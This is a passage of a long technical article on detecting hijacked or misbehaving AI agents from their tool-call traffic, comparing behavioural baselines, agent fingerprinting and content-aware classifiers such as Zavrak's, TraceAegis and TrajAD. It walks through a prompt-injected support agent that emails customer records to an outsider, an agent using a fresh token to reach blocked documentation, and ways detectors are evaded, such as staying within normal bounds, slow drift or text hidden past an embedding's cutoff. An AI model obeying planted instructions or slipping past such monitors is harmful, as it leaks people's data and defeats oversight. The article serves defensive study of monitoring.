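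The study included no human traffic, so it can't show how well the same features separate agents from people. It does show that a malicious website could put the agent's owner at risk by identifying the model from its behaviour and then planting instructions known to work against it.

### Human rules on an agent's account

Inside an organization, detection is often difficult because the alert rules were written for employees. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security vendor Exabeam, argues that agents need their own baselines because they don't keep human habits. The article offers no measurements, and Exabeam has an interest in the conclusion because it sells behaviour monitoring. The article's reasoning can still be checked against the support agent.

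Rules that flag activity outside working hours fail most clearly on agent traffic. If customers write at night, the support agent reads their records at 3 a.m., and an alert meant to catch someone using an employee's stolen password goes off every night. The time of a session can still be informative for some agents. If an agent runs only on the first of the month, its schedule is stricter than an employee's, and a session on the twelfth would be worth checking.

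"Impossible travel" rules flag an account that connects from two places too far apart for a person to have travelled between them in the time available. Suppose an employee in London logs in, and five minutes later an agent using the same account connects from a data centre in Virginia. The rule would flag the account although nothing is wrong. Some hosted agents would trigger such a rule even if their owners never logged in. During four weeks of tests by Fayolle and colleagues, the cloud version of BrowserUse connected through 35 different networks and Skyvern through 34.

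A speed limit based on human pace would constantly flag some agents and miss others. TechRadar points out that an agent may contact dozens of services within seconds as part of one job, which would look alarming on an employee's account. But the browser agents in Xu and Li's experiment made requests more slowly than people did.

Volume rules have a similar problem. Suppose the company alerts on any employee who reads more than 50 customer records in a day. The support agent averages 120, so it would trigger the alert on almost every ordinary day. Raising the limit to 300 would stop these false alarms but miss case B, at about 240. The agent needs a limit based on its own past activity.

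Rules about what an account accesses work better, because they don't depend on human working patterns. TechRadar gives the example of a finance agent, which would normally use accounting systems but not human resources or software development systems. Similarly, the support agent has no reason to open payroll files at any hour or speed. But this rule would miss session A and case B, because both involve only the customer database that the agent uses all day.

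New destinations for data are also worth checking, but a rule against unfamiliar email addresses would flag a support agent's routine replies to first-time customers. A narrower rule could compare the recipient with the customer named on the ticket. It would catch session A if the two differ. If the attacker opened the ticket under their own address, the two would match, and the remaining sign of an attack would be that one customer was receiving 12 customers' records.

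Refused requests are another signal that works for agents as well as people. A refusal shows that the account tried to do something outside its permissions, whoever or whatever was using it. The calls that follow may reveal more than the refusal, as when the assistant confirmed that a fresh token was another route to blocked documentation. Agents also cause harmless refusals, for instance by guessing the name of a file they aren't allowed to open, or by repeating a routine job after an administrator has changed their permissions. A very broad credential produces few refusals of any kind. For example, the support agent is allowed to read every customer record, so session A contains no refusals.

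### People and agents on one account

These rules become harder to apply when a person and an agent use the same login. Claude for Chrome, for example, runs inside the user's browser and can use its cookies, the stored data that keep the user logged in. A service then receives both the person's and the agent's requests from the same account, computer and address.

Neither Kang and colleagues nor Xu and Li tested sessions in which a person and an agent take turns, and a single label for such a session could easily mislead. Suppose the support lead makes 20 requests with gaps of 0.6 seconds, and an agent then makes 10 with gaps of 3.2 seconds. The median gap for the session is 0.6 seconds, which doesn't reflect the agent's slower requests.

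Splitting the session into shorter stretches would help, but each stretch contains less evidence. When Lugoloobi and colleagues gave their classifier only the first 10 events of a session, its macro-F1 was 0.27, compared with 0.72 after 100 events. Telling an agent from a person should be easier than choosing among 14 models, but it would also be harder with so few events.

When a person and an AI assistant share an account, the result is both false alarms and missed intrusions. The assistant's night-time work may set off alerts about its owner. After a few such alerts, the security team may assume that any mechanical-looking activity comes from the assistant, which makes a thief's script easier to miss.

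### When an agent's credential stops looking like the agent

If the agent has its own account, the organization can reverse the test and look for traffic on the agent's credential that doesn't resemble the agent. It has an advantage over a public website because it can record how one known program connects and look for departures from that pattern, rather than having to recognise every agent.

Software running in a fixed environment can be very consistent. All of ChatGPT Agent's connections in Fayolle and colleagues' data had the same TLS fingerprint. Two of the three crawlers that Kang and colleagues tested each kept a single fingerprint through all 30 sessions, and the third alternated between two. If the support agent always connects from one data centre with one software library, a new location or fingerprint on its credential would be more surprising than the same change on an employee's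 account, since employees travel and replace their phones.

In case B, a thief using a separate program would probably differ from the agent in at least one of these respects. An employee who borrowed the credential to browse customer records by hand might differ in more. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifiers failed almost completely on an unfamiliar harness, which also suggests that replacing the software around a model visibly changes behaviour. That is encouraging for the reverse test, but it is inferred from browser sessions, and their experiments did not involve stolen credentials.

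Ordinary maintenance can produce the same signs. Fayolle and colleagues saw the TLS fingerprint change between two versions of Firefox, and a new model or a move to another cloud region could change an agent's timing. Someone has to compare each departure from the agent's usual traffic with the record of planned changes, or the security team will investigate routine upgrades as possible attacks. Traffic that matches the usual pattern isn't proof of safety, since an attacker inside the agent's environment may be able to use its software and address.

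The reverse test can't detect session A because the calls came from the real agent, running in its usual place. The planted text changed only what the agent was doing.

### Identification and harm

Website operators may want to let some agents in. Fayolle and colleagues give the example of an agent booking a train ticket for its user, which a railway may be glad to accept while it blocks other automated traffic. Xu and Li design their test to let agents in and keep simple scripts out. A hijacked agent would also pass that test, because a language model is still choosing its actions.

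Nor would a perfect classifier separate session A from session C, since it would correctly attribute both to the support agent.

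## Learning what is normal for an agent from counts, times and sequences

In session A, the support agent does only what it is allowed to do, under its own account and from its usual computer. But it reads 12 customer records, which it rarely does in one session, and baseline detection is meant to measure how rare that is. The operator chooses what to compare, such as sessions or days, and reduces each one to a few numbers. The operator then uses past data to decide which values are normal and where to set the alert threshold. Because agents change, the operator must keep the baseline up to date.

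The numbers in this section come from metadata, meaning facts about a tool call other than its text, such as the tool's name, the time and the caller.

### Choosing what to compare and what to count

A detector can miss an anomaly if it compares only days or only sessions. Session A adds 12 customer reads to a daily total that averages 120, with a standard deviation of 15, so a detector that compares only days would miss it. In case B, a detector that compares only sessions would miss the thief, because each of the 40 sessions contains 3 reads, which is normal, and only the daily total is unusual. An operator can make both comparisons, but each produces its own false alarms.

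Sharad, in *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep*, lists the signals that make raw logs useful: frequency, rarity, velocity, sequence and drift from the baseline. Sharad writes for Splunk, which sells this kind of analysis, but the list is a reasonable starting point. Amazon Web Services, in *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, recommends choosing measurements for each type of agent, because generic thresholds cause false alarms or missed detections. For a customer support agent, it suggests measuring the volume of outgoing email and the number of retrievals across different customers. The retrieval count suits session A well, but the operator needs customer identifiers to calculate it, which are in the tool arguments that OpenTelemetry omits by default.

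Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, tests a more elaborate set of features. For the last 20 calls, the detector calculates the share that went to each tool, how varied each tool's arguments were, and four statistics describing the gaps between calls. One version learns what is normal from the current session alone and starts scoring at the 20th call. It would never score Session A, which has only 14 calls.

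### Scoring counts and times

The z-score measures how many standard deviations a value lies from the average:

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

Here *x* is the new value, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation in the baseline. If session A takes place on an otherwise average day, the day has 132 customer reads and *z* = (132 − 120) / 15 = 0.8. A day with case B has about 240 reads, so *z* = 8. A common rule is to flag any *z* above 3. If daily totals followed a bell curve, about one harmless day in 740 would exceed that.

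The number of reads per session doesn't follow a bell curve. Most sessions read one record, a few read many, and none can read fewer than zero. A quantile threshold avoids assuming any particular shape. The operator sorts the past values and finds *q*ₚ, the smallest value that at least a share *p* of them stay at or below. The rule is then:

flag the session if *x* > *q*ₚ

If future sessions resemble past ones, this rule flags at most a fraction 1 − *p* of harmless sessions. With 100 sessions a day, a 95th-percentile threshold can cause about five false alarms daily, and a 99th-percentile threshold about one.

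Session A triggers an alert because its 12 customer reads are four times the 95th percentile of 3. Its length doesn't trigger one, since 14 calls is exactly at the 95th percentile. The 95th percentile isn't enough to tell whether 12 reads would also exceed a 99th-percentile threshold, which depends on the 1% of sessions with the most customer reads.

The same formulas apply to times, such as the gap between calls or the time since the agent last ran. Daily and weekly rhythms complicate this. The operator can compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks, but four weeks of data provide only four examples of each hour of the week.

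False alarms also add up when every feature has its own threshold. Four features that each flag 5% of harmless sessions could together flag up to 20%. Shavit instead combines all the features in one score, the Mahalanobis distance:

*D* = √((φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ))

In this formula, φ is the list of feature values, μ is their averages, and the matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. With a single feature, *D* is the absolute value of the z-score. With several, *D* can be high when each value is ordinary but the combination is unusual. For example, if the support agent's long sessions usually consist of searches and ticket updates, a long session made up almost entirely of customer reads gets a high score.

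### Scoring the order of calls

Counts ignore order. To include it, the operator can work out how often each tool follows each other tool. If *p*(*b* | *a*) is the share of calls to tool *a* that a call to tool *b* directly follows, the surprise of a session with calls *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ is:

*S* = −Σ log₂ *p*(*a*ₜ | *a*ₜ₋₁), summed from *t* = 2 to *n*

A step that happens half the time adds 1 bit, and a step that happens one time in eight adds 3 bits.

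Suppose that in the support agent's baseline, half of all searches lead to a customer read, one read in eight leads directly to another read, and one in four leads to an email. Session A goes from search to read once, from read to read 11 times, and from read to email once. Its surprise is 1 + (11 × 3) + 2 = 36 bits. Longer sessions have more total surprise, so session A should be compared with sessions of similar length. If ordinary sessions average 1.4 bits per step, one with 14 calls, like session A, would total about 18 bits.

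A step that never occurred in the baseline has a probability of zero, which makes its surprise infinite. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on agent reliability, avoids this with Laplace smoothing, which adds 1 to every count. The estimate becomes (*c*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*c*ᵢ + *m* + 2), where *c*ᵢⱼ is how often step *j* followed step *i*, *c*ᵢ is the total for step *i*, *m* is the number of possible steps, and the 2 stands for ending in success or in failure. If the support agent had made 1,000 customer reads and never followed one with a search, the first such search would add about 10 bits of surprise.

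This score uses only the previous call to judge each new one, so it treats the tenth read in a row as no more surprising than the second. The operator could use the last two calls instead, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* includes a statistical test of whether that improves the predictions enough to justify the extra complexity. Looking back two calls instead of one raises the number of probabilities to estimate from 12 to 48 for an agent with four tools, and from 756 to more than 21,000 for an agent with 28.

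Some agents also routinely repeat the same type of step. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) sorts the steps in 347 agent traces into broad types and finds that 68% of execution steps are followed by another execution step. If the support agent followed one customer read with another 68% of the time, the 11 repeats in session A would add about 6 bits instead of 33.

### The same scores for sessions A and C

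Session C, the support lead's harmless request after an outage, has the same 12 customer reads and one email. If it also begins with one search, every score is the same:

| Measure | Baseline | Session A | Session C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 95th percentile 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Customer reads | 95th percentile 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Surprise of the sequence | about 18 bits at this length | 36 bits | 36 bits |

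Sessions A and C give the formula the same input, so no threshold or other formula using that input can flag A without also flagging C. The details that separate them most clearly, the email's recipient and the text of the ticket, are in the content, not the metadata.

Outside this example, Shavit's behavioural detectors caught only 7–12% of hijacks within a session at a 5% false positive rate. Guessing at that rate would catch 5%. Metadata baselines also miss an attacker who stays within the agent's normal bounds.

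### From Unix users to agents

Most of this method is decades old. Denning's 1987 model profiled past behaviour using counts of events, the time between them and the resources they consumed. It could compare new activity with the profile using averages and standard deviations, or the probability of moving from one kind of event to the next.

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues built profiles of programs instead of people in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). They recorded system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. Their detector moved a short window along the record and stored in a database which calls followed which, and at what distance. In later records, it counted every combination missing from the database as a mismatch.

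The researchers mainly tested sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent it 112 artificial messages designed to cover its normal behaviour, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the database needed only about 1,500 entries, and almost no new combinations appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Successful attacks on sendmail caused mismatch rates of 0.3–4.2%. A forwarding loop, a fault rather than an attack, had a mismatch rate of 1.8%, higher than the rates for two of the attacks.

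Forrest and colleagues attribute this stability to program code being mostly static, with system calls at fixed places. In an agent, the model chooses each call as it runs. Liu and colleagues describe a medical agent that can correctly send a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress to either orthopaedics or psychiatry first, so they profile shorter groups of calls whose internal order is stable. A previously unseen combination of calls is weaker evidence that something is wrong in an agent than it was in sendmail.

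Checking only for unfamiliar combinations would also miss session A. If a harmless session in the baseline contains three customer reads in a row, a detector with a window of three calls would find nothing new in a run of 12 reads. It would need counts or probabilities to detect that the run is unusually long.

*Computer Intrusion* (Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues, 2001) compared six ways of spotting an impostor on someone else's Unix account. The data contained only the names of the commands people ran, because the researchers had left out the arguments for privacy reasons. Each of 50 users had a profile made up of their first 5,000 commands. The researchers inserted blocks of 100 commands from 20 other people into the later data, and those analysing the data didn't know where the blocks were.

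The methods raised false alarms on 1.4–6.7% of the harmless blocks and missed 30.7–65.8% of the impostors' blocks. The researchers aimed for a 1% false alarm rate with four of the methods, but none achieved it. At a 1% false alarm rate, even the best methods missed about 70% of the impostors' blocks. Maxion and Townsend extended these experiments in *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines*. They wrote that the reasons for the disappointing results are not obvious, possibly because most reports don't trace where a detector's errors come from.

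Schonlau and colleagues regard their test as a worst case because the impostors were ordinary users doing ordinary work, whereas a real intruder may do stranger things. A hijacked agent can be close to that worst case because it keeps using its normal tools. Session A, for example, includes only tools that the support agent uses every day.

The method that did best at false alarm rates between 1% and 5% ignored the order of commands and looked for ones that few people used. Nearly half the commands in the training data had only one user. An agent with four tools makes almost no rare calls for such a method to find, although an agent with a large catalogue of tools may make more. Agent sessions are also short. Schonlau and colleagues scored 100 commands at a time and found that longer blocks worked somewhat better, but the support agent's median session has 6 calls.

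An agent's job, however, is often narrower than a person's, which makes its behaviour easier to profile. A detector for agents can also use information that Schonlau and colleagues lacked, including the arguments of each tool call if the operator records them. Their results are a reason not to expect much from tool names alone, but they don't show how often a modern detector will fail.

### New agents without a history

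A new agent has no history to compare its sessions with. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting data for two to four weeks before relying on a baseline. The support agent would complete 1,400 to 2,800 sessions in that time, enough to estimate a 99th percentile, but an agent that runs once a month might complete only one. For one of their methods, Schonlau and colleagues had 50 scores per user, which they judged too few to determine a 99th percentile, so they combined data from all users to set the thresholds.

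The usual remedy is to borrow a baseline from a peer group of similar agents and rely on it less as the new agent's own data accumulate. A simple formula does this:

estimate = (*c* + *v* × *q*) / (*n* + *v*)

If a new agent has taken a certain step *c* times in *n* chances, and its peers take that step with frequency *q*, the agent's estimated frequency is (*c* + *vq*) / (*n* + *v*), where the weight *v* sets how many observations the peers' experience counts as. Suppose 4 of a new agent's first 10 customer reads lead directly to another read, while its peers repeat a read one time in eight. With *v* = 30, the estimate is (4 + 3.75) / 40, or about 19%. If the agent keeps repeating 40% of its reads, the estimate reaches 39% after 1,000 reads. One of the methods that Schonlau and colleagues tested also pulls each person's command frequencies towards the average for all users.

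An agent's peer group should consist of agents with similar tools and tasks, which may not be the agents owned by the same department. Schonlau and colleagues note that unusual behaviour is easier to spot in a uniform community than in a diverse one. If a support agent's peer group includes an agent that exports customer data in bulk, 12 reads by the support agent will look modest.

An operator can also run the new agent on test tasks before release, much as Forrest and colleagues sent artificial messages to sendmail. This gives the detector an initial baseline, but real customers will write things the tests did not include.

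### Changes of model, prompt or tools

An agent's normal behavior can change when its model, prompt or tools change. A new model may search twice where the old one searched once, a revised prompt may tell the agent to check more records, and a new tool adds steps that the baseline has never included. Forrest and colleagues tied each database of normal behavior to a particular software version and configuration. An operator can likewise keep a separate baseline for each combination of model, prompt and tools. AWS recommends dashboards that show anomalies alongside deployments.

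If each version has its own baseline, an agent with a new version every week would never build up the two to four weeks of history that AWS recommends. The previous version can serve as the new one's peer group, with less weight if the change was large. Version numbers also don't reflect every change, since a provider may update a model without changing its name.

Behaviour can also shift when nobody has changed the agent. AWS separates data drift, where the inputs change (for example, when an outage brings in unusual tickets), from concept drift, where the relationship between inputs and outputs changes. It recommends tracking gradual change with rolling windows, which drop old data as new data arrive. It suggests weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents, and warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually trigger alerts every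 day.

A rolling window can also miss a persistent problem. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) notes that statistical baselines may lose sensitivity when anomalous behaviour persists, because it gradually becomes part of what counts as normal. Suppose the support agent's daily customer reads rise by 2% a week. The average never rises by more than about 0.3 standard deviations from one week to the next, but after half a year it has gone from 120 to about 201, 5.4 standard deviations above the original baseline.

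*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) instead fixes the reference when someone authorises the agent and never updates it. In one simulation, the share of actions using low-risk read and query tools fell from 72% to 26%, while writing and sending rose from 20% to 70%. No action broke a rule, but the deviation score rose from 0.154 to 0.217. The score changed less dramatically than the behaviour because it was already well above zero before the drift. A harmless new version of the agent could produce the same rise.

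An operator can follow both AWS's advice and Fernandez's method by keeping two baselines. A rolling baseline can trigger daily alerts, while a fixed one shows how far the agent's behaviour has drifted since someone last approved it. When the drift grows large, a person has to decide whether there is a good reason for it, such as more customers, before replacing the fixed baseline.

### Different kinds of request

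One baseline for all of an agent's work can be too loose for some tasks and too strict for others. The support agent may need one customer record for a refund and 12 after an outage. With a separate baseline for each task type, 12 reads would be normal in an outage session but unusual in a refund session. Session C might then pass without an alert, and session A would stand out if its ticket was of a type that rarely needs more than one record.

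This requires a reliable task label that doesn't come from the ticket's text, because an outsider can write a ticket. It also leaves less data for each task type. If the support agent's 100 daily sessions fall evenly into 20 types, two weeks provide only 70 sessions of each, which is too few to estimate the 99th percentile reliably. A few broad types, such as "one customer" and "many customers", may work better than a long list.

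### Harmful sessions in the training data

Many detectors learn from sessions that the operator assumes to be harmless. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* states this assumption for its own detector. To be sure which past sessions were harmless, an operator would already need a good detector.

If harmful sessions do get into the training data, as the coding assistant's password leaks would have, their effect depends on which statistic sets the threshold. Suppose 20 harmful sessions with 12 customer reads each are mixed in with 1,400 ordinary ones. The 95th percentile hardly moves, but the harmful sessions make up 1.4% of the total, so the 99th percentile is now at least 12 and session A no longer exceeds it. Reviewing the most extreme sessions by hand before training is therefore worth the time, because those sessions determine the highest thresholds.

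Updating the profile creates the same risk every day. One remedy, from Schonlau and colleagues, is to use two thresholds, one for raising an alarm and a stricter one for adding data to the profile. Their rare-command method raised an alarm at scores above 0.2319 but learned only from blocks that scored below −0.05. Blocks with scores in between raised no alarm and left the profile unchanged. Another method added a block only if the blocks before and after it were also free of alarms. It also halved the weight of old counts every 5,000 commands, or roughly once a week for the support agent.

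If a profile is updated only with very ordinary data, it becomes narrower with each update and the thresholds fall, until normal variation looks like an attack. This badly hurt one of the six methods. Updating improved the results of two methods, while two others did better when they kept their original profiles.

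## Detectors that read the content and order of tool calls

A detector that reads arguments and responses as well as metadata might distinguish session A from session C. But it has to turn the text into a score and learn to recognize harm from example sessions. The published results depend heavily on how researchers made those examples.

Sultan Zavrak's *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (May 2026) compares eight classifiers on MCP traffic and measures how much the text contributes to detection.

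### A session as a graph

Zavrak represents each session as a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each node is a tool call and holds the tool's name, arguments and response. An order edge joins each call to the next. A data-flow edge joins two calls if text from the earlier call's response reappears in the later call's arguments, which suggests that the agent carried information from one to the other.

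The software adds a data-flow edge if the later arguments contain the first 50 characters of the response, or any of its first five words that has more than four characters. It skips responses longer than 1,000 characters, where accidental matches are likely.

To encode sessions A and C, suppose that the search in A returns the ticket with the planted text, the search in C returns a list of customers affected by the outage, and both emails quote all 12 customer records. Each graph then has 14 nodes and 13 order edges. If every record begins with the customer's name, each graph also has 12 data-flow edges, one from each read to the email. The two graphs have the same shape, so only the text in the nodes can separate them:

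| Node | Text in session A | Text in session C |
|---|---|---|
| search_tickets, response | a complaint, then an instruction to collect 12 records and email them | a list of customers affected by the outage |
| read_customer, 12 nodes | customer records | customer records |
| send_email, arguments | an outside address and the records | the support lead's address and the records |
| send_email, response | "accepted for delivery" | "accepted for delivery" |

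The graph of session A has no edge from the ticket to the email, which is the one an investigator would most want. The ticket supplied the attacker's address, but the software would add that edge only if the address were among the ticket's first five words. The graphs also leave out anything that reached the agent without a tool call. Session A's graph would not contain the planted text if the ticket had arrived as the agent's task instead of through the search, and session C's graph does not contain the support lead's request.

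### From text to a score

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Zavrak uses a small public model to compute one embedding of 384 numbers for each call's arguments and another for its response. It reads only the first 512 characters of each, so an attacker could hide an instruction by placing it after that point.

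For comparison, Zavrak tests a metadata version. It replaces the embeddings with the tool's name, the length of the response and a hash of the arguments, a number that is always the same for identical arguments but doesn't capture their meaning. This version doesn't include times or a direct count of calls, so it doesn't test everything that a baseline built from counts and times could use.

Because sessions differ in length and a classifier needs a fixed-size input, Zavrak takes the average and maximum of each number over all calls in the session, which gives 1,536 numbers for the text version. Three of the classifiers are graph neural networks (GraphSAGE, GCN and GAT), which first mix each node's numbers with those of its neighbours along the edges. The other five work directly on the averages and maximums. They are a plain neural network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine,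 and two tree ensembles (XGBoost and random forest), which combine many decision trees that split sessions by comparing the numbers with thresholds.

### Results on RAS-Eval

Most of the results come from RAS-Eval, a set of 80 agent tasks such as checking a calendar for appointments. Fu, Yuan and Wang (2025), in *RAS-Eval*, ran the tasks with eight language models. They also produced attacked versions of the tasks by replacing a tool's arguments, its response or both with attack text. Zavrak uses 605 of the benign sessions, all containing tool calls, and 3,797 of the attacked sessions. The table gives results on tasks not used in training.

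| Classifier | AUROC | Attacked sessions flagged | Benign sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, metadata only | 0.640 | – | – |
| GAT | 0.891 | 83.2% | 17.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.891 | 77.7% | 18.0% |
| Plain neural network | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| GCN | 0.902 | 78.9% | 13.1% |
| GraphSAGE | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
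| XGBoost | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |

Adding the text makes a large difference, as the comparison of sessions A and C would suggest. The order of the calls seems to add little. The two best classifiers have no information about order, because they use an average or a maximum over all calls, which is the same in any order. Zavrak also concludes that most of the signal comes from the text embeddings, not the graph.

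The paper also states that detectors using only metadata score about 0.64 regardless of architecture, but the evidence for this is weak. One table gives 0.640 for GAT and another gives 0.640 for GraphSAGE, which may be the same result under two names.

Detection depends on how much text the attack changes. In one test run, GraphSAGE flagged 86.9% of sessions in which the attack changed both arguments and responses, 81.8% of those in which it changed only responses, and 36.8% (21 of 57) of those in which it changed only arguments. Zavrak attributes the low rate for arguments to the fact that swapping one file path or identifier for another barely changes the embedding.

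The embedding is unlikely to reveal session A by its email address. The embedding model has no information about which addresses belong to the company, and replacing an internal address with an external one is a small change. A rule that checks the domain would do better. The planted instruction in the ticket is a larger change, so it should be easier to detect from the embedding.

### The same tasks in training and test

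Zavrak's most useful finding is that a detector can score higher when sessions of the same task appear in both the training and test data. The main experiments put 70% of the tasks into training, 10% into validation and 20% into the test, so no task appeared in more than one group. Many studies instead divide the sessions at random, which lets sessions of the same task fall into different groups. When Zavrak tried this with GAT, the AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.898 using metadata and from 0.891 to 0.992 using text.

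Zavrak's explanation is that the classifier memorises tasks. Each task uses its own set of tools, so the classifier can identify a session's task from the tool names and learn which tasks are usually labelled "attacked".

The way Fu and colleagues built RAS-Eval suggests why that label is so easy to guess. Attacks can target the input and the output of each tool, so a task that uses *n* tools allows up to 2²ⁿ − 1 combinations of attacks, which is 3 for one tool and 255 for four. But every task has at most eight benign sessions, one for each model. If all combinations are present, about 97% of the sessions of a four-tool task are attacks, compared with 27% for a one-tool task. A classifier can therefore guess the label from the task alone.

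Separating the tasks prevents this, but training and test tasks that use the same tool can still contain the same attack text. Fu and colleagues wrote 58 sets of attack text for 29 tools and reused them across tasks. The AUROC of 0.975 may therefore partly reflect recognition of familiar wording. A stricter test would keep some attack texts out of training, because a real attacker is unlikely to use a sentence from the training set.

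### Mostly attacks, and all on one model

Attacks make up 86% of the RAS-Eval sessions in Zavrak's data, whereas nearly all of a working agent's sessions are harmless. That imbalance can inflate an F1 score. Zavrak describes the F1 scores as macro-averages, but the 0.972 reported for random forest can't be one, because a classifier that flags 19.1% of benign sessions can reach a macro-F1 of at most about 0.95. The figure is consistent with the F1 for attacked sessions alone, and flagging every session would score about 0.93 on that measure.

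The shortage of benign sessions also makes the false positive rates imprecise. Each test used a fifth of the 605 benign sessions, or 121, so XGBoost's 7.1% amounts to eight or nine false alarms per test. There are too few benign sessions to show whether the classifier could run at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which a busy operator might need.

The other weakness, which is harder to repair, is that Fu and colleagues ran the benign tasks on eight models but the attacks only on GLM-4-Flash. A classifier could therefore score well by learning how GLM-4-Flash writes tool-call arguments.

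Zavrak checked whether the metadata reveals which model produced a session, but didn't check the text. A classifier for identifying GLM-4-Flash's sessions among the benign ones reached an AUROC of 0.41, slightly worse than guessing, so tool names and response lengths don't seem to reveal the model. But the best results use the text, where a model's style is most likely to show, and Zavrak acknowledges that the check doesn't rule out that the text reveals the model.

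Running the same check on the embeddings would have been an obvious next step, since it needs no new sessions. RAS-Eval doesn't allow a fully clean comparison between attacked and benign sessions from one model, because it has at most 80 benign sessions from GLM-4-Flash. Until someone runs attacks on several models, it will be unclear how much of the 0.975 comes from detecting attacks.

### A harder set of sessions

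Zavrak's classifiers did much worse on a second dataset. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) used language models to write the 1,000 agent sessions in *ATBench*, with simulated tool responses, and had five reviewers check the labels. They built safe and unsafe versions from the same scenario. In the safe version, the danger may be absent or the agent may handle it correctly.

In this design, a session's topic is only weakly related to its label, and a planted instruction can occur in a session that ends well, so a detector cannot rely on either one. It has to determine what the agent did with the instruction, which is close to the problem of telling session A from session C.

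Random forest was the best of Zavrak's classifiers on ATBench, with an AUROC of 0.784. It flagged 61.3% of the unsafe sessions and 21.1% of the safe ones. Even GPT-5.4, a far larger general-purpose model, reached an F1 of only 76.7% when Li and colleagues tested it. Zavrak attributes the low scores to subtle attacks and short sessions, which had a median of two or three tool calls. The paired scenarios probably contribute too.

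Combining the datasets raised XGBoost's AUROC to 0.986, but this result is weaker than it looks because the combined data included 832 extra benign sessions from a third source that had no attacks. A classifier could therefore improve its score by recognising sessions from that source. Zavrak makes the same caveat.

All these sessions come from benchmarks rather than real use. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) brings ATBench somewhat closer to practice by adapting its risk categories to two agents that people use.

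### TraceAegis

Unlike Zavrak's classifiers, which learn from examples of attacks, TraceAegis (Liu et al.) learns only from normal sessions. It checks whether a new session follows a workflow the agent has used before, and whether each step fits the information that led to it.

One of TraceAegis's two test agents works in a clinic. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, uses a triage tool to find which departments suit the patient, and then gets a checklist from each department. TraceAegis arranges these tools in levels, with the keyword tool on level 1, the triage tool on level 2 and the 18 departments on level 3. It starts from each tool's earliest position in any past session and adjusts the levels until they fit all the sessions. Tools on the same level can be called in any order.

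TraceAegis uses the levels to cut a session into short units. A visit to orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units, keywords → triage → orthopaedics and keywords → triage → psychiatry. A language model then reads the text in each unit and writes a rule, for instance that knee pain leads to orthopaedics. It merges rules of the same type, so this rule may later cover knee or arm pain.

TraceAegis first checks a new session for units that never occurred in the past and flags the session if it finds one. If every unit has occurred before, a language model compares the conditions in the session with those in the rules. Liu and colleagues' published prompts include one for this comparison, although Zavrak's overview lists TraceAegis as working without a language model at this stage.

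Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal sessions for the clinic agent, and the same number of each for an agent that handles purchase requests. Half the abnormal sessions contained an unfamiliar and malicious sequence of calls. The other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

TraceAegis's best F1 was 0.965 for the clinic agent, using DeepSeek-V3, and 0.936 for the purchasing agent, using GPT-OSS-120B. Without TraceAegis, the same two models scored 0.850 and 0.648. False alarms varied more across models. The published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with a test of 300 benign and 300 abnormal sessions. For that split, TraceAegis would have flagged about 3% of the benign clinic sessions using DeepSeek-V3, but about 36% using the smaller Gemma-3-27B.

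The levels matter more than the rules. With GPT-OSS-120B on the clinic sessions, removing the rules lowered F1 from 0.948 to 0.892, while removing the levels lowered it to 0.499. Without the levels, the language model mixed several medical visits into one rule and left out some symptoms.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The agent normally tests its findings and then writes a report. In one attack, a hidden payload in a configuration file made it write the report first. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such disturbances, or 94.3%. This figure is the share of attacks caught, though the paper calls it accuracy, and it gives no false positive rate for this test.

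The method suits these agents because their workflows are nearly fixed. The support agent's workflow varies more, and TraceAegis would probably not flag the structure of session A. It would split the session into 12 copies of search → read → email, a sequence the agent uses every day. Splitting the session this way loses the total number of reads, which a simple baseline flags.

A learned rule that emails go to the customer named on the ticket might still catch session A, but session C would also break that rule because its email goes to the support lead. TraceAegis could learn to distinguish the two only from earlier sessions with similar requests from the lead.

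TraceAegis never discards a learned relation between tools, so if one harmful session is mixed in with the normal training sessions, the detector could permanently accept that session's sequence of tool calls.

### TrajAD

TraceAegis flags sessions but doesn't learn from labelled mistakes. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to find the first step at which a session went wrong. The model looks for agent errors, not specifically attacks.

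Training requires sessions with a known faulty step, and few exist, so the team made their own from a public collection of successful sessions in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated household tasks. They damaged a step in the middle of a session and had a language model write the rest as if the agent had carried on from there. Because they chose which step to damage, nobody had to search for the faulty step to label it.

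In a damaged session, the agent may reason wrongly, call the wrong tool, add a pointless loop, or carry on after the task has become impossible or is already complete. The team paired each of 31,742 damaged sessions with its original, for a total of 63,484. Reviewers who checked 500 of the sessions agreed with the type of error in 96.2% of cases and with its position in 94.5%.

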